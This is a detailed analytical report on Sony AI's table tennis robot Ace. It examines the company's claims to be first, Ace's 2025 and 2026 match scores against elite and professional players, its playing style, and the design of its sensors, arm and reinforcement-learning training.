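Some reports instead made Ace seem weaker than it was. Kyodo News described it as "still unable to defeat professional athletes". That was a fair summary of the Nature article, but it was out of date as a description of the robot by the day of publication. A JST report dated 24 June 2026 also covered only the April 2025 matches, although Sony AI had by then published Ace's results against all eight professionals it played in 2026.

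Dunham's Reuters report clearly distinguishes the April 2025 results from the later ones. It describes the April matches as "matches detailed in the study", states that Ace lost both professional matches, and attributes the later victories to Sony AI. It also attributes the claim that Ace was the first robot of its kind to the project's leader.

### The claim to be first

Sony AI has made several claims of this kind, and the easiest to defend concerns only table tennis. In its press release, the company called Ace the first known autonomous system that is competitive with elite and professional players, and wrote that no earlier robot had got beyond amateur level in competitive play. The best earlier result was from Google DeepMind's robot, which reached an intermediate amateur level. The April 2025 matches support Sony AI's claim for elite players, but the support for professionals comes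 almost entirely from the later rounds.

The press release also makes the broader claim that no robot had previously reached human expert level in "a commonly played competitive sport in the physical world". This would be wrong without the qualifier "commonly played". In 2020, researchers in South Korea reported that their curling robot, Curly, had won three of four matches against strong Korean teams. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich published results for Swift, an autonomous racing drone that had beaten three human champions in head-to-head races around a real course. The qualifier probably excludes both, because far fewer people race drones or play curling than play table tennis.

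In the April blog post, Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, called Ace the first expert-level demonstration of competitive play in the real world "across any sport". This seems inconsistent with Swift, which raced a physical drone against some of the best human pilots. The claim could be defended by arguing that drone racing is not a sport, or that it requires little physical effort from the pilot, but Stone makes neither argument.

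The claim in the *Nature* article has a different weakness. Curling is interactive and takes physical skill, so Curly may already have done what Dürr and colleagues believed they were first to show. But curling teams take turns, and a robot can plan each throw while the stones lie still. Ace had to respond to a moving ball within a fraction of a second, against an opponent trying to make it miss. Curling would not be a counterexample if the researchers had written "real-time" games. Drone racing happens in real time, but the pilots mostly have to fly the course quickly and avoid each other, while table tennis players have to respond to each other's shots.

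Another possible rival to Ace comes from running, which is also a common sport. On the Sunday before the article appeared, a humanoid robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. But Ace's matches had taken place a year earlier, and a runner does not have to respond to an opponent's every move. The Associated Press judged that competing with skilled athletes at the speed of table tennis was in some ways harder than running.

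Sony AI also grouped Ace with AI landmarks such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. The comparison is reasonable in that chess, Go and table tennis were all well-known tests that machines had long failed. It is less reasonable when it comes to strength, because Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat players at the top of their games, whereas the version of Ace in the *Nature* article lost to two players from a national league. ScienceAlert makes the same point, and Stone has said that some people are still better than Ace.

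Stone made the broadest claim, saying in Sony AI's press release that no AI system before Ace had shown it could perceive, reason and act well in real settings that are complicated and change quickly. Taken literally, this is too broad, because driverless taxis were already carrying passengers through city traffic. According to AI Directory's summary of Financial Times reporting, experts raised the related objection that Ace plays in a controlled setting where it can see almost everything it needs to, an advantage that a robot working around people in an unpredictable place would not have. In the Nature article, Dürr and colleagues suggested more cautiously that similar techniques could be useful in manufacturing and service robots.

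## The matches from December 2025 to April 2026

Ace's next known competitive matches came in December 2025, eight months after those in the *Nature* study. According to Sony AI's April 2026 press release, Ace played four new opponents that month, beating two elite players and one professional and losing to another professional. The release does not name them, but they must be the professionals Mayuka Taira and Kazuhiro Yoshimura and the elite players Honoka Nozaki and Haruki Maehara. Sony AI's project website profiles 13 people who have played Ace, and only these four first played it that month.

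Dunham reports that Taira lost a match to Ace in December. Yoshimura must therefore be the professional who won, although neither Sony AI nor the news reports say so directly.

### Taira and Yoshimura

Sony AI gives only one of Taira's results, the 2019 US Open final, and does not give her world ranking. Its goal was to beat a professional with a world ranking before the *Nature* article came out, so there is some doubt about whether Ace's win over Taira met that goal. If she had no ranking, Ace reached it only in 2026.

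Sony AI's account of the match describes one rally. Taira hit a smash that dipped towards the corner, Ace returned it, and Dürr clenched his fists and shouted "Yes!" The account leaves out the score and who won the point.

Yoshimura has the stronger record of the two. He won the men's singles at the Hong Kong Open in 2018, reached 34th in the world in September 2019 and won a team bronze medal with Japan at that year's Asian Championships. He was still 130th in November 2026, aged 30. None of the four men who played Ace in 2026 had ever ranked as high as 34th, so Ace's defeat by Yoshimura is weak evidence of how it would have done against an ordinary league professional at the time.

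### What is missing from the December results

Neither Sony AI nor the news reports have given game scores for the December matches, so it is unclear whether Ace beat Taira easily or narrowly, or whether it came close against Yoshimura. The match length is also unknown. It may have been best of five games, as against the professionals in April, or best of three, as in 2026.

Sony AI wrote in its June 2026 post that Ace had won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025. Sony AI must have meant Ace's first match, since Ace had already won a game against one of the two professionals it played in April 2025.

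The published results also leave out some of the people who played. Akito Saeki, an elite player from the April round, returned for the December tournament and appears in a Fortune photograph of it. Rui Takenaka, another elite player who had faced Ace before, also took part. A picture on AIhub shows the coach Yamato Kawamata playing Ace that month, although this may have been practice. Sony AI's count of three wins against four players covers only the newcomers.

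It makes sense to report newcomers separately because none of them had practised against the robot. But players who knew Ace may have done better against it, in which case Ace's full December record would look worse than its record against newcomers. Dunham reports that Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace, but does not say when they were played.

The December results are too few to show by themselves that Ace had improved. A robot that won 60% of its matches against elite players, as Ace did in April 2025, would win two in a row 36% of the time. One win in two matches against professionals, after none in two, could also be luck. Most of the evidence for improvement comes from spring 2026, when Ace played many more matches and Sony AI published every score.

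### The scores from February to April 2026

Ace played 24 best-of-three matches against eight professionals on six days. In the table, Ace's points come first and semicolons separate matches. Matches without external umpires were internal assessments.

| Date (2026) | Opponent | Sex | Best world ranking | External umpires | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | Nagao | F | 195 (April 2017) | No | 11-4 11-7; 11-9 11-8; 11-5 11-8 |
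| 26 February (matches 1 and 2) | Shiomi | F | 32 (March 2018) | No | 11-6 11-4; 11-9 10-11 7-11 |
| 26 February (matches 3 and 4) | Shiomi | F | 32 (March 2018) | No | 11-7 11-8; 11-5 9-11 11-0 |
| 4 March | Ono | M | 296 (September 2025) | No | 9-11 7-11; 7-11 5-11; 6-11 5-11 |
| 18 March | Shiomi | F | 32 (March 2018) | No | 11-10 11-7; 11-3 11-3 |
| 18 March | Shunsuke Okano | M | 179 (January 2026) | No | 11-5 11-5; 11-0 11-3 |
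| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara | F | 13 (August 2022) | Yes | 11-1 11-3; 11-6 11-2; 11-6 6-11 11-5 |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | M | 99 (September 2017) | Yes | 11-3 11-2; 9-11 7-11; 11-5 7-11 9-11 |
| 25 March | Igarashi | M | 211 (January 2026) | Yes | 11-8 5-11 10-11; 11-10 11-5 |
| 21 April | Miu Hirano | F | 5 (July 2017) | Yes | 11-6 11-3; 11-3 11-7 |

Sony AI lists the players by surname and gives first names only for Kihara and Hirano. Okano's first name comes from Table Tennis Reference's *OKANO Shunsuke*, which gives his best ranking as 180th in December 2025. This differs from Sony AI's figure by one place and one month. The same page shows Okano's side losing a T.League game 10-11 in January 2026, so the league still allowed games to be won by one point shortly before Ace's matches.

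### Who the professionals were

Hirano has achieved the most of the eight. Besides her two Olympic team medals, she won the World Cup in 2016, the Asian singles title in 2017 and a singles bronze at the 2017 World Championships. She finished fifth in the singles at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Kihara is four years younger. In 2019 she upset Hirano, then ninth in the world, and became the youngest singles finalist ever at the Japanese national championships. She won a doubles bronze at the 2025 World Championships. Her singles ranking rose from 26th in April 2026 to 19th in September, so she was not in decline when she played Ace.

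Nagao and Shiomi were further from international play. Both left the T.League in 2025 for the Japan Table Tennis League, where many teams belong to companies, and neither had a world ranking in April 2026. Shiomi had led the world under-21 ranking in December 2020.

Sony AI lists two of the four men, Ono and Okano, at TT Saitama from 2024 to 2026. The other two, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, had most recently played for Shizuoka Jade. Okano and Igarashi reached their career-best rankings in January 2026, two months before they played Ace. Ono had reached his in September 2025 and had since dropped about 60 places. Ryuzaki no longer had a ranking.

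### Nagao and Shiomi in February

Ace won all six games against Nagao. She scored at least seven points in four of them, so the games were closer than the match results suggest, but she never reached 10.

Shiomi was the first of the 2026 opponents to beat Ace. In their second match, Ace won the first game 11-9 and was one point from winning the match at 10-10 in the second. Shiomi won that point to take the game, then won the third 11-7. Ace won their other three matches that day.

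The fourth match ended with Shiomi losing the third game 11-0 after winning the second 11-9. It was her tenth game of the day, and fatigue may partly explain the score. A league match is best of five, so a player plays at most five games in it.

When Shiomi returned on 18 March, she lost both matches. She came within a point of winning the first game, but scored only three points in each of the last two. Her share of the points fell from 41% on the first visit to 34% on the second.

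### Ono and Okano

Ono beat Ace in all three of their matches on 4 March without losing a game. Ace scored nine points in the first game and no more than seven in any of the other five. If the two had been equally strong, Ono would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games, so he was very probably the better player that day.

Although Ace had improved for almost a year since April 2025, it won a smaller share of the points against Ono (37%) than it had against the two professionals it played that month, Ando and Sone (41%). A player with a 37% chance of winning each point wins about one game in nine under the scoring used here, so losing all six games was roughly what Ace could expect.

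Two weeks later Ace played Okano, whose world ranking in April was more than 150 places better than Ono's. The result was the most one-sided of the spring, with Okano scoring 13 points in four games and losing one of them 11-0.

The players' general strength does not easily explain these two results. Ono's style may have happened to work well against Ace. Table Tennis Reference describes Okano as an attacking player who uses the handshake grip and the same rubber on both sides of the racket, a conventional set-up that Ace may have often faced in training. Sony AI does not describe Ono's style or explain how he won.

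Sony AI may also have changed the robot between 4 and 18 March. The company added shots from internal assessments to Ace's training, and some of these may have come from the matches against Nagao, Shiomi and Ono. Shiomi's worse result on her second visit also suggests that Ace had improved. But Sony AI does not date any of its improvements, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from two or three matches against one person. A rematch with Ono would have been the simplest test, but none is known to have taken place.

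Okano was probably the first player with a current world ranking to lose to Ace in 2026. Nagao and Shiomi were no longer on the ranking list in April, and Ono had beaten Ace. If former rankings also count, Ace's first win over a ranked player that year was against Nagao on 17 February.

### Three professionals on 25 March

The eight matches of 25 March were the first of the year with external umpires. Ace won five of them: all three against Kihara, one of three against Ryuzaki and one of two against Igarashi. Gizmodo reported three match wins against professionals that month, but three was the number of opponents Ace beat at least once that day.

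Kihara is the highest-ranked player Ace has beaten, based on rankings at the time of the match, and she lost all three of their matches. She lost the first game 11-1 and scored 12 points in the first four games combined. In the third match, she won a game 11-6 before losing the decider 11-5. If Sony AI lists the matches in the order they took place, her share of the points rose from 15% in the first match to 27% in the second and 44% in the third.

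Ryuzaki improved even more abruptly. He lost the first match 11-3, 11-2, taking 19% of the points, then won the next two, taking 53% of the points across the two. A change that large is unlikely to be chance alone, and the obvious explanation is that he needed a match to get used to the robot or to find something that worked against it.

Ace won more points than Ryuzaki, 65 to 54, but lost four of their seven games and two of their three matches. Its lead came entirely from the first match, which it won by 17 points. Ryuzaki outscored it by six points over the other two. In the third match, each side won 27 points. Ace took the first game by six points, and Ryuzaki took the other two by four and two.

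Igarashi had the closest contest with Ace. Each won one match, and Ace scored 48 points to Igarashi's 45. Igarashi won the first match on the last possible point, at 10-10 in the third game. Ace won the second match 11-10, 11-5. Unlike Kihara and Ryuzaki, Igarashi did worse in his second match than in his first.

### Hirano on 21 April

Hirano played Ace the day before the *Nature* article appeared, too late for Sony AI to include the result in the press release. She lost 11-6, 11-3 and 11-3, 11-7.

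Afterwards Hirano asked, "Is there really anyone who can beat this?" Four of the seven professionals who had played Ace before her that year had won matches against it. Shiomi and Igarashi had each won one, Ryuzaki two and Ono three. Sony AI quoted Hirano's question near the top of its June post and again in its monthly summary.

The result against Hirano was probably Ace's most impressive judged by the opponent's past achievements, but not by her strength at the time. Kihara ranked five places higher than Hirano that month and had won a game. Hirano also played only two matches, so she had less time to adjust than Kihara or Ryuzaki.

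### The overall record

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches (71%), 37 of the 53 games (70%) and 525 of the 892 points (59%). Against the professionals it played in April 2025, it had won 41% of the points.

| Opponent | Matches Ace won | Games (Ace first) | Points (Ace first) | Ace's share of points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagao | 3 of 3 | 6-0 | 66-41 | 62% |
| Shiomi, both visits | 5 of 6 | 11-3 | 147-95 | 61% |
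| Ono | 0 of 3 | 0-6 | 39-66 | 37% |
| Okano | 2 of 2 | 4-0 | 44-13 | 77% |
| Kihara | 3 of 3 | 6-1 | 72-34 | 68% |
| Ryuzaki | 1 of 3 | 3-4 | 65-54 | 55% |
| Igarashi | 1 of 2 | 3-2 | 48-45 | 52% |
| Hirano | 2 of 2 | 4-0 | 44-19 | 70% |
| All | 17 of 24 | 37-16 | 525-367 | 59% |

Ace tended to win games by larger margins than its opponents did. They averaged about five points in the 37 games they lost and scored five or fewer in 21 of them. Ace averaged about seven points in the 16 games it lost and scored five in only three of them, two against Ono and one against Igarashi.

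Sony AI's conclusion that Ace was "capable of consistently outperforming professional players" is fair for five of the eight opponents, against whom Ace won most or all of its matches. It does not fit the other three, since Ace split its matches with Igarashi, lost two of three to Ryuzaki and never won a game against Ono. The 71% win rate also depends on how many matches each opponent played. A quarter of the matches, and five of Ace's 17 wins, were against Shiomi.

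In a monthly summary published after the June post, Sony AI (2026) wrote that Ace had beaten "seven ranked professionals". Only four of them (Okano, Kihara, Igarashi and Hirano) had a current ranking in April. The June post more accurately describes the group as players with a current or recent ranking, although "recent" is a loose description for Nagao and Ryuzaki, who both reached their career-best rankings in 2017.

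Judging by the scores, Ace may have kept improving during the spring. Against the four women, it won 62% of the points on 17 February, 59% on 26 February, 66% on 18 March, 68% on 25 March and 70% on 21 April. The last two women had the highest current rankings of the four, so one would have expected Ace's share to fall. The results against the men show no such pattern, as Ace did far better against Okano than against Ryuzaki and Igarashi a week later.

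There is also some evidence that players learned to play Ace within a single visit. Again assuming that Sony AI listed the matches in the order they were played, Ace won 63% of the points in the eight players' first matches and 56% in their second. All but Okano and Igarashi did better in their second match. With so few players this could be chance, but it agrees with Dürr's remark that professionals are good at adapting to an opponent. Any such effect would have had to outweigh the players' fatigue. It would also mean that first meetings make Ace look somewhat stronger than it would be against the same people over a season.

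### After April 2026

The matches against Hirano are the latest that Sony AI has reported. As of late November 2026, its *News & Blog Archive* had no reports of Ace matches since the June post. The company may have played more matches without publishing the results, as it did with some in 2025. It has not announced a rematch with Yoshimura, Ono or Ryuzaki, the three professionals with winning records against Ace since December 2025.

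## How Ace won and lost points

In April 2025, Ace won points mainly by returning the ball reliably and varying its spin, and rarely by overpowering its opponents. Opponents scored against it mostly with fast topspin shots. Both findings come from the *Nature* article, as summarized by Sony AI, JST and several news outlets.

| April 2025 | Ace | Human opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points won directly on serve (elite matches only) | 16 | 8 |
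| Fastest shot | 16.4 m/s | At least 19.6 m/s |
| Usual type of winning shot | Several types | Fast topspin |
| Strength of winning shots | About the same as its average shot | Stronger than their average shot |

### Points won on serve

The serve totals in the table come from Sony AI's April 2026 press release. Each side serves about half the time, so the totals are comparable. If each of the 24 points had been equally likely to go to either side, Ace would have had about an 8% chance of winning 16 or more. Ace's serves were probably harder to return, but luck could also explain the gap.

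Eight extra points over 13 games is a small advantage, about 0.6 points per game. But three of the five matches went to a deciding game, so it could have changed the result of one of them. At least three of the elite players were facing Ace's serves for the first time and might have returned them better with practice. The press release doesn't include serve totals for the two professionals.

Ace also seems to have handled opponents' serves much better than Google DeepMind's robot did. In DeepMind's side study, serves accounted for 23% to 43% of the points the robot lost. The elite players won 8 points directly from serves against Ace. That was at most 13% of their total, since they scored at least 60 points even if the deciding game they won started at 6-6. The two studies may have counted serve points differently, and the count of direct points leaves out those the server won by attacking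 a weak return.

### Returning spin

Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spin of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. According to Sony AI, the return rate stayed above 75% across this whole range. Some reports treated this minimum as an average. ScienceAlert wrote that Ace returned 75% of spinning balls, and Techlicious, a consumer technology site, wrote that it returned 75% of incoming shots.

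The difference matters because a player who returned exactly 75% of balls would not be very steady, making four returns in a row only 32% of the time. Ace's average within the range must have been higher than 75%, but the press release does not include it.

Ace's return rate is still far better than that of DeepMind's robot, whose rate fell to zero as underspin increased. But Sony AI gives no return rate for spin above 450 radians per second, which is less than half of the 1,000 that professionals can reach. The data therefore shows that Ace could handle moderate and fairly heavy spin, but not how well it handled the heaviest.

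A return counts as successful if it lands on the table, even if it is easy to attack. A robot could therefore have a high return rate and still lose many points because its returns were too easy to attack.

### Speed and winning shots

According to JST, the faster of the two speeds in the table is that of a human player's shot, which Ace returned. Sony AI writes on its project website that Ace can "return balls at linear velocities of up to 19.6m/s", which could also be read as the speed of Ace's own shots. The players may have hit faster balls that Ace missed.

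According to SlashGear's summary of the study, the human players' winning shots tended to be stronger than their average shot, while Ace's were much like the rest of its shots. The players won points mostly with fast topspin, whereas Ace scored with several types of shot. Nature Asia similarly reports that Ace won points by using different types of spin rather than simply by hitting faster shots.

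A human player usually waits for a ball that is high or slow enough to attack, then hits it hard. Ace apparently did not play this way. Techlicious calls its winning and ordinary shots "statistically identical", but this probably means only that the researchers found no significant difference. They had at most a couple of hundred of Ace's points to analyse, so they could have missed a small difference.

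This pattern has two possible explanations, and both could be true. Ace may have won points without extra power because its opponents misjudged the spin or made the first mistake. It may also have failed to recognise chances to finish a rally, which would fit chief scientist Peter Stone's view that Ace's tactics still needed work.

Fast topspin may have been especially effective against Ace because, as Sony AI later discovered, the robot's simulator made very fast balls drop too soon. Walia adds that the professionals exploited Ace's limited reach and speed and its trouble with extreme or highly deceptive shots, but does not say how often. Ace's trouble with deceptive shots is a little surprising, since it can wait until the ball is in the air before committing to a stroke. Perhaps these shots worked because of an unusual flight or bounce rather than a disguised stroke.

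### Rally length

Techlicious reports that Ace's rallies averaged 5 shots, compared with 3.9 for rallies between humans. The figures may come from the *Nature* article, but neither Sony AI's announcements nor the journal's press release includes them. Techlicious is also not very reliable on Ace. It gives the whole system's reaction time as about 10 milliseconds, which is the delay of the perception system alone, and it calls the later matches against professionals "rematches", although Ace faced new opponents.

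The figure of 3.9 shots per rally is plausible. *Reproducibility and Validity of a Stroke Effectiveness Test in Table Tennis*, a study of a training test, cites earlier measurements from regional players' official matches, in which rallies ranged from 1 to 12 shots and the largest group, about 35%, lasted between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. At the professional pace of about two shots per second, counting both players, a rally of 3.9 shots would take around two seconds.

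If the averages are right, they imply a moderate difference in steadiness. Suppose every serve is good and both players return each ball with the same probability *r*. The average rally then has 1/(1 − *r*) successful shots, including the serve. An average of 3.9 corresponds to a return rate of 74%, and an average of 5 to 80%. If Ace's opponents returned only their usual 74%, Ace would have needed to return about 86% for rallies to average 5 shots.

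Longer rallies would fit the idea that Ace won by consistency, but they would also result from a lack of finishing power, because a player who rarely attacks gives the opponent more balls that are easy to return.

### The net ball and the backspin shot

One of two shots that attracted particular attention came in a rally against an elite player, after the ball clipped the net and changed course. Players replay the point if a serve does this, but in a rally the ball stays in play as long as it lands on the table. Ace adjusted, returned the ball and won the point, according to Walia. A film from the *Nature* article, which Robohub reproduces, shows the robot changing its movement after the ball touches the net.

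A person would have had very little time to do the same. A ball moving at 8 metres per second takes about 0.17 seconds to travel from the net to the end of the table, which is less than the roughly 0.23 seconds an elite player needs to react. Ace's total delay is about 0.02 seconds. People do return balls that hit the net, especially when the net slows the ball down, but they often have to reach for the ball with an improvised stroke.

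Sony AI considers these reactions evidence that Ace can generalise to situations that are rare and hard to simulate. The film shows Ace doing so at least once. However, Sony AI has not reported how many net balls Ace faced or how many it returned, and researchers tend to choose good examples for a film.

The other shot surprised the former Olympian Kinjiro Nakamura. Griffiths describes Ace hitting the ball soon after the bounce and putting backspin on it in a way Nakamura had never seen. Hitting the ball that early leaves little time to judge its height and spin, and backspin requires the racket to cut under the ball at a precise angle.

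Griffiths writes that experts had considered the shot physically impossible, which goes further than Nakamura's own remark. Griffiths also says Nakamura spoke to the *Times*, but according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, he spoke to the researchers, who published his remarks in the article. The remark is one expert's reaction to one shot, so it shows that Ace could play in unfamiliar ways, but not that such shots won it many points.

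### Hitting the ball early

Nakamura's shot was an example of Ace's tendency to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would be better to move back from the table. Peter Dürr, the project leader, told Sony AI that this behaviour "just emerged" during training and is "something that we don't particularly like".

Hitting early gives the opponent less time. In a rally where each player hits the ball about once per second, hitting it a tenth of a second sooner removes a tenth of the opponent's time between strokes. Waiting and stepping back gives a player more time and more room for a long swing, which helps produce power and heavy topspin. Good players do both, depending on the ball.

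Dürr worries that always hitting early may reduce the variety of Ace's shots. He expects its timing to become more human as it tries a wider range of actions during training. Ace may have learned to hit early because that worked well enough, and training then did little to push it towards alternatives. Hitting early might also have limited Ace's spin, though Dürr does not make that connection.

For the 2026 matches, Sony AI changed the training so that Ace received more reward for leaving time between the bounce and the stroke. This should have encouraged Ace to hit the ball later, but the company has not published measurements of Ace's timing before and after the change.

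### Speed and spin in 2026

Ace played more aggressively in December 2025 and March 2026 than in April 2025. According to Sony AI's press release, it hit the ball faster, aimed closer to the edges of the table and played quicker rallies. Nobody has published a new comparison of its winning and average shots, so the earlier finding that it won points without extra power may no longer hold.

According to Sony AI's June post, Ace's speed and spin had both increased by the matches of February to April 2026, enough to match the professionals' speed but not their heaviest spin.

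The June post shows that the strongest professionals could still produce more spin than Ace, so one of Stone's remarks seems slightly too generous to the robot. He said in April 2026 that the version of Ace in the *Nature* article did not hit as hard or with as much spin as people, "but now it is". Stone was comparing Ace with elite players, however, and may have been right about them.

Sony AI suggests that more spin could help Ace rise further up the professional ranks. This is plausible, but Ace won most of its 2026 matches without the heaviest spin, so beating many professionals does not require it. Sony AI has not published Ace's return rates for 2026, which could help show whether Ace lost points by failing to return such spin.

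### What the opponents said

Sony AI supplied the comments by Mayuka Taira and the elite player Rui Takenaka in a Reuters story carried by Onmanorama. It also published a selection of Miu Hirano's first impressions itself, so the company chose whose opinions became public. Its June post quotes Hirano, who lost both of her matches, but not Ono, who won all three of his. The published comments were not entirely flattering, though, since Takenaka explained how to beat the robot.

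Players can notice things that the published measurements miss, such as whether a return was easy to attack. They are less reliable about how often something happened, and can only guess at its cause. Taira and Hirano had also only just encountered the robot they were describing.

Taira said that Ace was very hard to predict and showed no emotion, so it was impossible to sense which shots it disliked. Its unpredictability fits the measurements from April 2025, when Ace scored with several types of shot and did not hit its winners noticeably harder than its other shots. Sony AI also designed Ace to vary its play by choosing from a set of skills for each shot, partly to make it harder to predict.

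Another reason, according to Dürr, is that Ace learned its strokes in simulation rather than by watching people, so it reacts in ways that surprise them. This would probably matter most the first time a player faces Ace. A robot's lack of expression does not hide its weaknesses completely, because an opponent can still see which shots win points against it.

Takenaka, who has beaten Ace, found one such weakness. Ace returned serves that had complex spin with complex spin of its own, but it returned a simpler ball when Takenaka used a knuckle serve, which has little or no spin. Takenaka could then attack on the third shot of the rally (the server's first stroke after the return), and considered this the key to winning.

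One plausible explanation is that Ace depended partly on its opponent's spin. A player can add to the spin already on the ball, for example by answering underspin with heavy topspin. When the ball has no spin, the player has to create all of it. If Ace produced less spin than people at the time, as Stone said of the April version, its replies to knuckle serves would have had relatively little spin.

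This problem would not show up in either of Sony AI's main serve and return figures. Ace's plain return would count as a success in the return rate, and Takenaka's attack would not count as a direct serve point. But the account comes from one player and is undated, so the weakness may have been limited to certain versions of the robot.

Ace's steadiness and positioning impressed Hirano most. She said that it made no mistakes in steady rallies and could handle both spin and hard hitting. Ace seemed to be in position already wherever she placed the ball.

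Hirano's description of Ace's positioning matches a change in training that rewarded the robot for moving early to where it would hit the ball. Her claim about mistakes needs to be read more narrowly, because she won 19 of the 63 points in their matches and also described Ace making a mistake and then carrying on. She was probably comparing Ace with human players in long, even exchanges, where it may well have been close to faultless.

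Hirano said that mind games did not work on Ace. The scores cannot directly test this, but they show that Ace could still lose several games in a row. In the 2026 matches, Ace won only two of the nine games it played immediately after losing one in the same match. Three of the seven losses were to Ono, who may have been too strong. In the other four, the opponent may have found something that worked and kept doing it.

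Hirano thought serve and power could break through Ace's defence, especially from male players. This fits the April 2025 finding that people scored mostly with fast topspin, and Ace lost more often to men in 2026. But Sony AI has not published how Ono, Ryuzaki or Igarashi won their points, so it is unclear whether they beat Ace in the way Hirano expected.

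## How Ace works and what changed between the matches

In April 2025, Ace used twelve sensors around the court to measure the ball's flight and spin, a trained neural network (the policy) to decide how to move, and an arm with eight joints to make the stroke. Sony AI kept this design for the 2026 matches but modified each part.

### Measuring the ball

Nine cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second, according to Sony AI. Software finds the ball in each picture by its colour and shape, then combines the views to calculate its position to within about 3 millimetres. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 centimetres between pictures.

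Spin would be hard to measure with these cameras. The ball is only a few pixels wide in their pictures, and its speed blurs the logo. A heavily spinning ball also makes about four-fifths of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as one-fifth of a turn the other way.

*Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) describes the three devices that measure the ball's spin. Each contains an event-based sensor, whose pixels register only changes in brightness and do so almost instantly. Two small mirrors turn to follow the ball, and a telephoto lens refocuses in about 3 milliseconds as the ball's distance changes. Because the mirrors cancel out most of the ball's movement across the sensor's view, the remaining changes in brightness come mainly from the logo rotating with the ball.

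The most accurate way to get the spin from this data is to try many possible spins. For each one, a program turns the recorded changes back by the amount the ball would have rotated. The correct spin lines them up into a sharp image of the logo. On a motorised test stand, this method had an average error of 1.2%, but it took about 37 milliseconds, which is too slow for a rally.

Hu and colleagues therefore used the slow method to label thousands of recorded shots and trained a neural network on them. The network estimates spin within 3 milliseconds. The half of its estimates with the highest certainty differed from the slow method's by 8.8% in spin rate and 6.4 degrees in axis direction.

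This method fails when the logo faces away from the sensor, so the three devices are placed in different positions and Ace uses the most certain estimate. In seven matches against elite players, the logo was out of sight for more than half of the ball's flight in only 2.2% of shots.

### Reaction time

Sony AI reports two latencies for the April 2025 robot. The perception latency of 10.2 milliseconds covers the sensors and the software that works out the state of the ball. The whole-system latency of 20.2 milliseconds also covers choosing a movement and getting the arm to respond.

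Sony AI does not break down the other 10 milliseconds. Mukai and colleagues found that the arm follows its commands with a delay of less than 6 milliseconds, including communication. If that figure also applied in April 2025, about 4 milliseconds would remain for the policy's calculations and everything else.

Ace begins to respond after 20 milliseconds, in which time a ball moving at a steady 20 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres. An elite player needs about 230 milliseconds, in which time the ball would travel 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table. Neither reaction time includes the time needed to move the racket to the ball and complete the stroke.

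### Moving the racket

The control computer sends the motors new target positions every millisecond, so Ace can correct a swing that has already started. Two of its joints slide the base around the court, and the other six rotate the arm. Mukai and colleagues consider eight joints the minimum for competitive play: three to position the racket, two to angle it, and three to control the speed and direction of the stroke.

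Three of the rotating joints turn in the same plane, so their speeds add up at the racket. In a test of full swings repeated every 0.8 seconds, the centre of the racket reached 22 metres per second. The arm is symmetrical and has no separate forehand and backhand. Between shots it points the racket away from the table, ready to swing to either side.

At top speed, the racket was up to 12.8 centimetres behind its target position, which would be enough to miss the ball. Nearly all of that gap came from a constant delay of just under 6 milliseconds. Sony AI built the delay into its simulator so the policy could learn to allow for it.

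### Training in simulation

Sony AI trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a reward for good results and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. Training on the real robot would have been slow and dangerous, so all of it took place in simulation. The simulated shots started from situations recorded in human play.

During training, a second neural network, called the critic, estimates how much reward an action is likely to bring. The policy uses these estimates to improve. Ace's critic was "privileged", meaning it received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only the kind of imperfect data that real sensors produce.

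This works because Sony AI needs only the policy, not the critic, once training is over. During training, the critic can give more accurate feedback when it has exact data on what happened, while the policy has to learn to combine uncertain measurements and anticipate where the ball will go. Dürr doubted that the approach would work on a physical robot until he saw the results.

The April 2025 policy was transferred from the simulator to the real robot without further training, so the simulation had to be accurate for the arm as well as the ball. In the later hardware tests by Mukai and colleagues, the model of the arm predicted the racket's position to within about half a millimetre on average, against a target of 4 millimetres.

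It is less clear whether Ace practised whole rallies. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said the robot improved by playing against itself. But *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (Bi, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI policy that trained only on single shots. If the match policy was trained the same way, it had little chance to learn how one shot sets up the next, which would help explain why Ace's tactics lagged behind its skill.

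### Why serves needed a different method

A serve does not depend on what the opponent does, so Sony AI could plan each one in advance and store it. Ace then performs the serve without tracking the ball or correcting its swing. This would not work in a rally, because every incoming ball is different.

Serving is also physically harder in some ways. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026) write in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* that the racket has to cut across the path of a falling ball with no spin, which requires more precision than hitting an oncoming ball. The ball must then bounce on both sides of the net, which limits how hard Ace can hit it.

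Ace's toss copies recordings of people tossing the ball with one arm. For the stroke, a program tries different values for up to ten settings, including the timing of the hit and the angle and velocity of the racket. It simulates each serve, penalises faults and rewards qualities such as heavy spin or a low flight over the net. Expert players then try to return the best serves from the real robot, and the team stores the difficult ones in Ace's library. In a match, Ace picks a little-used serve with a different spin from the previous one.

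### What Sony AI changed

Sony AI listed its main improvements in June 2026, and its technical papers add details about several of them.

| | April 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for serves | Genetic algorithm | Bayesian optimisation |
| Toss used in the search | One average path | Many recorded paths |
| Serves in the library | 15, all from the right | 22, from both sides |
| Weights in the policy | About 2 million | About 4.5 million |
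| Weights in the critic | About 6 million | About 51.5 million |
| Policies used in matches | Several | One, with nine skills |
| Two main parts of the base | 12.4 kg | 8.3 kg |
| Ball detection delay | About 10 ms | 8.5 ms |

The earlier network sizes are estimates, based on Sony AI's statement that the policy grew about twofold and the critic about eightfold.

### New serves

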